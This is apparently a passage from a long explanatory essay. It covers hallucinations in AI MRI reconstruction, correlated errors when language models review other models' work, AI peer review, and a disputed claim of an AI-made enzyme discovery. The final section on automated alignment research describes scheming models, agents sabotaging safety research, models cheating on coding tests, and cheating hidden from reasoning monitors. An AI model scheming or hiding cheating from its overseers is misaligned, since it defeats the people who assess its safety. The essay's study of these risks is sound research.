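| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

AIRS Medical came first in every track on both measures. Three of the five finalist teams, including AIRS Medical, had trained their networks on SSIM, and the other two had used a closely related score, so the networks were ranked by the same or nearly the same metric they were trained on. The radiologists' judgments did not rely on SSIM, and in 16 of the 18 cases they preferred the finalist with the highest SSIM. This is decent evidence that a large difference in SSIM reflects a difference in image quality. But the radiologists saw only images that had already scored well on SSIM, and they reversed the order of ATB and Neurospin, whose SSIM scores were almost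 equal.

The radiologists also found false anatomy. In a fourfold image, Neurospin's network added a false blood vessel, possibly because metal surgical staples had disturbed the signal nearby. ATB's network blurred the edge of a tumour and, in an eightfold image, added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added a false groove on the brain's surface, or perhaps a false vessel. Some networks also made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which is arguably worse, because a radiologist has no reason to examine normal-looking anatomy more closely.

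In at least one case, an early layer of the network seems to have created an artefact that later layers reshaped into a normal-looking structure. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Brain Reconstruction Challenge*, Riemenschneider, Muckley and colleagues trace the false vessels and groove to aliasing, which produces ghostly copies in the image. This fits the same explanation, since a network that has learned to remove these copies may sometimes make one look like real anatomy instead.

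The images with these hallucinations had high SSIM scores because SSIM averages scores from small windows across the whole image, so a small false structure barely lowers it. In an image 320 pixels square, a window seven pixels square has 98,596 possible positions, and only 256 of them touch a false structure ten pixels square. Even if the score at all 256 fell from 0.96 to zero, the average would drop by only 0.0025. A single false vessel could change a diagnosis yet lower the average by less than the gap between AIRS Medical and ATB in the fourfold track.

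SSIM can penalise differences of no medical importance. One team set the empty background around the head to nearly zero, where the reference images had noise. Muckley and colleagues estimate that this lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, more than a hundred times the penalty in the example above. In the 2019 challenge, one team trained a separate network just to put background noise back into its images.

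At fourfold acceleration, the radiologists saw little difference between the finalists' images for some patients. They were much less satisfied with the other two tracks, and several said that none of those images would be acceptable. Some of the problems in the Transfer track arose because GE's files lacked some extra measurements that the Siemens and Philips files contained, and many networks couldn't handle the difference without changes.

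Knoll and colleagues had reported no invented structures in the 2019 finalists' images, even at eightfold acceleration. Several things changed in 2020, including the body part and the instructions to radiologists. The organisers also switched from skipping lines at random to skipping them at nearly regular intervals, as hospital scanners do. Random gaps produce aliasing that looks like noise, while regular gaps produce recognisable copies of the anatomy, so the new pattern may have made false vessels more likely. The challenge wasn't designed to separate the effects of these changes.

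### Small disturbances and large errors

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, on worst-case inputs rather than the ordinary scans used in competitions. An algorithm searched for tiny changes to the image or its measurements that would alter each network's output as much as possible.

Disturbances to the input data too faint to see could produce obvious distortions in the reconstructed image. Milder distortions were more worrying because the new features could pass for real anatomy. Antun and colleagues also added a small heart symbol to a brain image, and it faded from the reconstruction by a network called AUTOMAP as the disturbance grew. Compressed sensing still showed the heart when given the same disturbed data.

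They also tested whether the networks could reproduce details unlike anything in their training data, by adding playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost them completely, and one of the MRI networks blurred them badly. Two other MRI networks reproduced them well. One of these was AUTOMAP, which had lost the heart under a disturbance, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a network will pass the other.

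In a third test, extra measurements made the images from several networks worse. Those networks had adapted to a particular pattern of gaps, and filling some of the gaps changed that pattern.

The null space explains much of the sensitivity to small disturbances. The two similar coils from the earlier example read 4 and 3.95 for the image (3, 1), and 4 and 3.90 for (2, 2). A method that gets both images right has to change each pixel by 1 when the second reading changes by 0.05. Noise of that size could then turn (2, 2) into (3, 1), adding a contrast that isn't there, or do the reverse and erase a real one. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves a general version of this result ("kernel" is another name for the null space). If a method accurately recovers two images that give nearly the same readings, some inputs will make it falsely add or remove features. A more cautious method avoids this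 by giving up some real details.

Networks may not be unusually vulnerable to such disturbances. Antun and colleagues had designed their disturbances to disrupt the networks and then tried the same ones on compressed sensing. Darestani and colleagues designed separate disturbances for each method, using ten knee images, and found that compressed sensing was vulnerable too. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, even found standard networks resilient to such disturbances, including on real MRI data. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive than classical methods in the worst case.

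These replies answer the claim that networks are unusually fragile, but they don't show that either approach is safe. Patient movement and coil failures can disturb a scan without any attacker, and nobody in this dispute established how often harmful disturbances occur in hospitals.

Darestani and colleagues found that a disturbance designed for one of their trained networks had only a mild effect on compressed sensing, and vice versa. Comparing the images from the two methods could therefore expose errors caused by such disturbances. It wouldn't have helped with the bone spur, which neither method could recover.

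### When the reference image has the same flaw

Researchers can measure hallucinations by comparing reconstructions with full scans. This works only if the reference images are sound, and *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) shows that they often may not be.

Raw scanner measurements are scarce, so researchers often download finished MRI images and calculate what the scanner would have measured. But scanner software has usually processed those images already. One common step, *zero-padding*, adds a border of zeros around the real measurements to give a smoother-looking image with more pixels. When researchers turn that image back into simulated measurements, the real data are in the centre, surrounded by artificial data. Reconstruction methods usually sample the centre most densely, so they receive a much larger share of the real data than the researchers think.

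In one example, a sampling pattern that covered 17% of the padded data covered 38% of the real measurements, so a researcher would report sixfold acceleration when the true figure was about 2.6. When Shimron and colleagues doubled the size of the data by padding, the measured error fell by between 26% and 42%, depending on the method and sampling pattern, without any real improvement. The error fell for compressed sensing as well as for the neural network, so the problem isn't limited to AI.

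JPEG compression had a similar effect. It removes fine detail, which makes an image easier to reconstruct. In one test, the default compression setting lowered the measured error by 30% with no visible change in the result. The problem didn't show up in the error score because the reference image used for comparison had gone through the same compression.

This can harm patients if a hospital uses the resulting network. When Shimron and colleagues trained a network on padded data and then gave it unpadded data, its performance fell by as much as 47%, and some fine details in the knee became hard to see. The fastMRI challenges avoided this problem by giving teams raw measurements. But the organisers of the 2020 challenge had simulated fast scans by deleting lines from slow ones. A scanner that actually skips lines may record a slightly different signal, so they recommended confirming the results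 on scans made that way before clinical use.

### In the clinic, without a full scan

Most methods for finding hallucinations compare the AI's reconstruction with a full scan, so they don't work when a hospital accelerates the scan and never collects the full one.

Kc and colleagues developed one such method at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It divides a reconstruction and its full-scan reference into small patches, and compares each pair of patches at different levels of detail. It flags a patch if the pair stops matching at a coarser level than it should. Working patch by patch avoids the dilution that affects SSIM. Kc and colleagues tried it on four brain scans of children, using the network that Bhadra and colleagues had trained on adults.

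| Data used | How the gap was filled | Patches flagged, out of 196 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No gap | 2 | 0.96 |
| Half | Zeros | 22 | 0.95 |
| A third | Zeros | 60 | 0.92 |
| A third | Neural network | 43 | 0.93 |
| A third | Classical method | 42 | 0.93 |

The network and the classical method both repaired some of the damage, but neither did as well as collecting half of the data. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches with the team found real anomalies in the great majority of them. Four scans are too few to rank the two methods, and some flagged errors might not matter for a diagnosis. The network's SSIM score was within 0.03 of the full scan's, even though it had more than 20 times as many flagged patches.

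*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that doesn't need a full scan. It uses the *feasible set*, which contains every realistic image that could have produced a given set of measurements y, allowing for noise. The measurements more or less determine the patient's anatomy if all of these images are nearly the same, but not if two of them differ by a tumour.

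In the two-pixel example, suppose that (3, 1) and (1, 3) are the only realistic images with a sum of 4. The distance between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so a reconstruction that returns one of them can be wrong by at most that distance. Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for methods whose images are realistic and fit the data. They also prove that such methods inevitably transfer some small false details if they are too stable or too confident, so the problem can't be eliminated completely.

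Deciding which images are realistic is difficult. In most of their numerical examples, Iagaru and colleagues use a finite collection of sample images. If that collection contains no patient with a particular abnormality, the calculated room for error can be small even when the scan can't settle whether that abnormality is present. If the network learned from similar patients, it would probably miss the abnormality for the same reason. The check doesn't depend on the network's weights, but it may still miss the same rare diseases.

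Another approach generates many possible images from one scan and treats the places where they differ as doubtful. Iagaru and colleagues warn that the resulting uncertainty scores can be badly calibrated, and that a hallucination may be scored as a feature with high confidence. The A-Lab's 100 network variants had the same weakness.

Software that looks for disease in the reconstructed image can't solve the problem either. Suppose two patients, one with a small lesion and one without, produce the same measurements. A deterministic reconstruction network will give them the same image, so a diagnostic program that sees only that image has to give them the same diagnosis. Access to the raw measurements wouldn't help, because those are identical too. If the reconstruction has erased the lesion, a second AI's finding of "no lesion" is not further evidence that the patient is healthy.

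A diagnostic program could still notice errors that leave a visible sign, particularly if its developers trained it to look for them. Training it on images from the same reconstruction network might help it allow for that network's regular distortions, but might also teach it to accept them as normal anatomy. Kc and colleagues propose a test for future work. Researchers would take scans in which experts have marked the lesions, reconstruct them with several AI methods, and see whether a detection program finds fewer lesions in the images with more hallucinations. This would test the two systems together, as a hospital would use them.

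Hospitals are adopting AI reconstruction before these questions are settled. According to Kc and colleagues, the number of AI products for reconstructing or enhancing medical images that the FDA authorises has grown by about 25% a year since 2018. Evidence also supports moderate acceleration. Muckley and colleagues cite a study of knee scans in which AI-reconstructed images at fourfold acceleration were clinically interchangeable with standard ones, meaning roughly that doctors could use either. Darestani and colleagues found that on 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, the networks reproduced the small features more accurately than compressed sensing, the classical method. A hospital that used compressed sensing instead of the networks might therefore miss more abnormalities.

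Interchangeability describes how a method performs over a group of patients, which may include few or no cases of a rare abnormality. It also applies only to the body part and acceleration tested. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study in which Hakim and colleagues tested Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial AI reconstruction product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was at least as good as in standard scans for 95.7% of the sequences (the individual scans in an MRI examination). But 84.8% of the sequences had new artefacts, and important regions such as the hippocampus and brainstem were less clear.

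These figures are weaker evidence that hallucinations are common than Iagaru and colleagues suggest, because an artefact can be an ordinary flaw that any radiologist would recognise, and some may have come from the faster scan rather than the AI. But two patients' scans showed new spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed no lesions there. Those sequences could expose the error because they came from new measurements of the same tissue.

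## Language models checking research done by language models

The extra MRI sequences could expose a false spot because the scanner measured the same tissue again. A language model that checks a research report usually takes no new measurements. It has the report, any files that come with it and its own weights, so its approval is worth less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. Researchers have measured this overlap in mistakes for several hundred models.

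### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong. They ignored questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

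| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance. The most extreme case was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they picked the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Using one to check the other would be practically the same as running one model twice, even though they come from different companies.

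Two strangers taking the same exam would probably also agree more often than the 33% expected by chance, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. This matters little for checking, because a wrong answer that both models choose gets through whatever the reason they agree.

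Kim, Garg and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed most. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74%. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and higher accuracy added 5. On both, more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for which company made them.

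Part of that rise could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and two models know every correct answer. Both will be marked wrong on exactly those questions, with the same answer each time, so they will appear to share all their errors. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a growing share of their recorded errors. It isn't obvious from the agreement figures how large this effect is, or whether it occurs at all.

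A third test was closer to reviewing, because the models had to make a judgement rather than pick a multiple-choice answer. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much error the models share, because each deviation is the model's rating minus the human one. If the human was unusually harsh on a résumé, both models appear too generous.

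Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that corrects for accuracy directly:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both were wrong, so they would agree 65.3% of the time overall. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means that the models are no more alike than independent models, and 1 is the maximum.

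The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to every option, rather than only its final answer. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their final answers differ even though their probabilities are almost the same.

By this score too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Two groups found this using different measures, which makes the result more credible, but both used multiple-choice exam questions, so errors in the answer keys could have affected both.

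The models in these studies are now old. The 2026 experiments by Kohli and by Ron and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors, but didn't test whether the correlation grows with model capability.

### From a shared mistake to an approved one

A checking model's miss rate depends fairly directly on how often it agrees with the generator's wrong answers. In an invented example, a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A second model checks each answer by working out its own and comparing the two. It gets 200 questions wrong, including 150 of the 300 the generator got wrong. If the two models pick the same wrong option in 60% of those 150 cases, the checker approves 90 wrong answers. If they matched at the chance rate of a third, it would approve 50.

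The checker also rejects 50 right answers, on questions that only it got wrong. It therefore approves 650 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and estimates the generator's accuracy at 74% instead of the true 70%. At the chance rate, the two kinds of mistake would have cancelled out, and the estimate would have been correct by luck.

Kim, Garg and colleagues ran this experiment on the leaderboard data, using each company's most accurate model as the judge in place of the answer key. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, and sometimes overrated their own company's models by more. They underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as an error. A weak checker therefore accepts some wrong work and also marks down a better generator for some of its correct answers.

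Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer each of 8,707 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored lower than Llama, 41% to 51%.

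Models similar to the judge also tend to be accurate, so a good judge should give them higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was weaker for larger judges in two of the three model families with more than one size, falling from 0.60 to 0.42 for Qwen and from 0.65 to 0.35 for Llama. Stronger judges may therefore be less swayed by similarity, but stronger models also make more similar mistakes. It isn't clear which of these opposing trends matters more for the models companies use today.

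### Shared beliefs, own work and familiar prose

A model might approve a mistake because it has the same false belief as the model that made it, because it favours its own text, or because it favours fluent and familiar text whoever wrote it. Using another company's model as the checker removes only some of these causes, so it matters which one applies.

The evidence is strongest for shared mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading another's, they compared only the letters of the chosen options. Authorship and style couldn't affect the grades, so the overrating of weaker models must have come from both models choosing the same wrong options. Most of the pairs combined models from different companies, so changing supplier doesn't remove this problem. On Helm, changing supplier reduced agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 points.

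The clearest evidence that models prefer their own work comes from the medical-image tests by Jin and colleagues, in which models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Some of this is another form of shared mistake, because a model that gives a wrong answer will often still judge it correct when asked again. Using a different model as the judge removes any part of the preference that depends on a model recognising its own writing. But Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured any model that answered questions in a similar way, even one outside their own family, so excluding the generator from the judging isn't enough.

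The effect of style is the hardest to isolate. The judges in that experiment read prose, and models that give similar answers may also write alike, so part of the correlation could come from familiar phrasing rather than agreement on content. A third model could reword every answer without changing its content to test whether the verdicts change. If fluent prose does sway judges, using a judge from a different company would probably help only a little, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and tend to write fluently. Fluent prose might also sway a human reviewer.

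Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on answers from the weaker one. The stronger model gained more when the two models' errors differed more. A weaker model can help train a stronger one by supplying knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

### Mistakes that a model can catch in its own work

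Checking with a similar model can still be useful. In the invented example above, the checker rejected 210 of the 300 wrong answers. This cut the error rate among accepted answers from 30% to about 12%, even though the checker's errors were heavily correlated with those of the model it checked.

Models are even better at checking work when errors are easier to find than to avoid, as in the puzzles and mathematics that Lu and colleagues tested. Anthropic's code reviewer is also useful, even though it uses the same model that writes most of the code. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Even in the medical-image tests, about a fifth of the second attempts conflicted with the original wrong answer, which is useful because a conflict shows that at least one answer is wrong.

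The difference often lies in whether the model can run a test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer checking a paper about simulating the motion of molecules. The AI reviewer opened the submitted code and noticed that a central step passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking for nearly duplicate rows. It then ran that step on a matrix with such rows, and the program failed. One human reviewer of the same paper had asked for a comparison with an established simulation method and suggested a more demanding application.

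The crash didn't depend on the model's opinion, so a bias in its weights couldn't have produced it. But running the code on an artificial matrix can't show whether the paper's simulations ever reached that condition.

### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

That example comes from the most detailed comparison so far of AI and human peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues chose 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals whose original manuscripts and human reviews were both public. They gave the manuscripts, along with any supplementary files and code, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could run programs and search the web, except the publisher's site. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

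Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from people and models. They judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance (0–2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
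|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat that reviewer, and the other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer. The result is impressive, particularly because the scientists picked the top-rated human after reading the reviews.

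But the limit of five probably helped the models. A reviewer who can make only five criticisms will choose the most important, while the human reviewers were free to also point out typos and unclear captions, which lower the average. Kim, Yoon and colleagues see the limit as making the test stricter for the AI, and they averaged the results by paper to allow for the different lengths. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating, but it doesn't remove the advantage of submitting only the most important criticisms. In total, the scientists gave full marks to criticisms from the top-rated humans 544 times and to those from GPT-5.2 259 times, so an author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible would still have done better with the human reviewer.

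Most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the models didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or treated minor points as serious. The scientists' ratings were also imperfect, since two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed about whether it was correct in 14% of cases.

#### What each side missed

A criticism counted as shared if two reviewers found the same fault in the same part of the paper. On average, a single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as the 26% raised by a second human.

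About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the other AI criticisms, though a smaller share were highly significant. So the models were finding real problems that people had overlooked.

The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, and found that 21% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers, about 3% for two humans, and 5% for a human and an AI. The three AI models came from different companies.

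The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference because the share of matching pairs depends on how long the reviews are. Two identical lists of four criticisms have 4 matches among 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine have 9 among 81, or 11%. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. Multiplying each matching rate by the length of the other list gives roughly 0.9 matches per criticism between two AI reviews and 0.3 between two human ones. By that rough measure, the AI reviews overlapped about three times as much as the human ones. The models also all worked from the same instructions, while journal editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise.

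The overlap limits what a panel of models can find. One model covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms. Three models working independently would have covered 1 − 0.73³, or about 61%, but the three covered only 46%, about as much as two independent reviewers would have. The result is almost the same for the human criticisms that received full marks: one model covered 36%, and three covered 59% instead of the 74% expected from independent reviewers. Part of the shortfall may come from criticisms that hardly any other reviewer, human or AI, would make.

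Together, the three models commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but they often raised different objections. Comparing only the passages that reviewers flagged would greatly overstate how well the AI panel could replace human reviewers.

There were 65,704 pairs to compare, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which ones matched. They tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87% of the true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the pairs that differed. For human reviewers, true matches are so rare that about half of the reported ones would be false alarms. The researchers corrected for this with

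true rate = (reported rate − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

For example, a reported rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.3%. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 makes mistakes at the same rate on every kind of pair. If it is more likely to report a match between two criticisms written in the style of a language model, the 21% figure is too high. The gap is large enough that a modest bias of this kind wouldn't remove it.

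#### What peer review leaves untested

These comparisons count only the problems that at least one reviewer raised, so they leave out any flaw that every reviewer missed. The study therefore can't give a miss rate, unlike the railway-signalling experiment, which used planted faults. The high overlap among AI reviewers makes it more likely that every reviewer on an all-AI panel will miss the same flaw, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

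The published papers are also a poor test of AI checking AI, because they date from January 2020 to October 2025 and most of the research was presumably done by people, whose mistakes differ from a language model's. The evidence on shared errors suggests that AI reviewers would do somewhat worse on papers written by a model than they did here. The models' training data may also have included some of the published papers, or even the reviews, which the models could then reproduce even with the publisher's website blocked.

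Conferences and journals already use AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that AAAI, a large AI conference, had AI reviewers assess all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026. Human review is unreliable at that scale. In two experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, separate committees reviewed the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

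### When a person reads the AI's review first

If AI and human reviewers notice different things, using both should catch more than using either alone. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recommend using both, with AI reviewers as complements to people rather than substitutes. But the human reviewers in their study wrote their reports before the three models produced theirs, so the AI reports could not have influenced them. In practice, a busy reviewer may read the AI's report first.

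*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's conclusions, or to stop looking for errors because a machine has already checked. Suppose an AI finds four flaws in a paper and a person working alone also finds four, two of which are the same. Together they find six. If the person instead starts from the AI's list, confirms its four and then finds only one more, the total is five. The person may also accept a false criticism. In the peer-review study, between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were incorrect or unclear. But a person who no longer has to look for routine errors has more time for difficult ones, so the total could also go up.

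The size of this effect in scientific review is uncertain. The inspectors in *VADE* missed many defects that a separate derivation had caught, as one would expect if a finished answer discourages people from looking for another. But that comparison didn't vary the order in which the same people saw the material. A direct test would use papers with planted errors, and would give some reviewers the AI's report at the start and others only after they had written their own. Without such a test, the benefit of adding a person to an AI review could be anywhere from almost nothing to that of a fully separate review.

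### A repeated DNA pattern, and who saw it first

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that involved AI at nearly every step, including the check on whether it was new. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system autonomously, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

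*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search through a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One Claude agent planned and carried out each piece of work, and a second reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. People saw only what the agents had selected, so they had to trust the agents about everything they discarded.

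One of the agents found a long run of evenly spaced repeats next to an unusual enzyme in raw DNA from viruses that infect bacteria. Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for anything similar. The team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Two measurements that don't depend on Claude's opinion are good evidence that the pattern is real. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into distinct short pieces of RNA. In data that others had already published, these pieces made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team doesn't yet know what the system does and has not yet shown that the enzyme is active.

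The finding's weak point was its novelty. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, claims to have described the same patterns earlier in unpublished work. Mestre told CNN in October that it was "essentially the same finding". Mestre had used Claude heavily during the doctorate and kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private account.

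Mestre acknowledges being unable to show that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and does not accuse it of doing so. Mestre thinks it more likely that the search drew on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic denies having learned from Mestre's conversations. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

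Anthropic has transcripts of the agent's sessions. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these show Claude identifying the reverse transcriptase family by examining its DNA directly. They also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the agent noticed the repeats in the data rather than recalling them. It is weaker evidence about how much the people who set the task had steered the search towards a promising area. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them.

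Other scientists disagreed about how much of a discovery this was. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". A biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

The second Claude agent was poorly placed to catch this kind of problem. It could have found a published paper that the first agent had missed, but neither could search an unpublished dissertation. A human reviewer with the same access would also have missed it, so the cause was a gap in the public record rather than the model's weights. Catching the problem took someone with information that the whole chain lacked.

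If Mestre's account is right and the two groups found the pattern independently, their agreement is further evidence that it is real, though it weakens the claim that the pattern was new. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if Claude had learned of the earlier work. Mestre's evidence is still unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

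## The argument that AI-checked alignment research can mislead

Biologists who doubt Claude's enzyme discovery can examine the same viral DNA. Nobody can do the equivalent for a claim that a new AI model is safe to release, because the claim is about what the model will do in situations it hasn't met yet. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if AI agents do most of the research behind such claims, a company could become confident that a dangerous model is safe. They think this could happen even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has five premises:

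1. Nobody can safely observe whether an advanced model would do serious harm, so a safety assessment has to rest on proxies.
2. People are systematically bad at judging what those proxies show and at combining them into one estimate.
3. Training agents on human approval leaves them with the errors that human reviewers miss.
4. Agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated.
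5. A released model may do harm before anyone finds the error, so trial and error can't correct it.

### What the assessment has to establish

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to study the next, and every step ends in an overall safety assessment. They define this as an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that merely cheats on a coding test to get a better score isn't scheming by this definition. The assessment could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), a risk report or one person's judgement.

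The risk estimate has to be both low and calibrated. If a company puts the risk at 1% for each of many models, about one in a hundred should turn out to be dangerous. No company releases enough models to check this by counting, and counting would mean waiting until a model proved dangerous. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after it, so errors can build up from one agent to the next. With an independent 2% chance of a serious error at each of five handovers, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%.

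Bowkis and colleagues leave out two other ways the plan could fail. The current agents might already be scheming and sabotage the research, or people and agents together might find no way to align the next model, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed. Because the argument doesn't depend on sabotage, proof that today's agents are honest wouldn't refute it.

### Tests that stand in for dangerous behaviour

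*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attributes the need for proxies to a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give a result that doesn't carry over to people. A company that wants more productive AI can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback, because a bad idea shows up as a poor benchmark score or a loss of money. The most direct test of alignment, however, would be to release an extremely capable model and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

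Researchers therefore use safer, indirect tests, and someone has to judge what the results imply about the model that the company wants to release.

One objection is that much alignment research has measurable results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers propose explanations and test their predictions. Neither a measurement nor an experiment can settle what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

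Much of alignment research falls into the two easier groups. For example, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave well beyond coding tasks, and that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can hide cheating without removing it. Other teams can repeat such experiments. Carlsmith considers AI unusually convenient to study, because researchers can look inside a model, alter it and run new tests at computer speed.

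The lack of one particular test also doesn't rule out a good prediction. Carlsmith gives the example that someone can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that he won't stab anyone with it.

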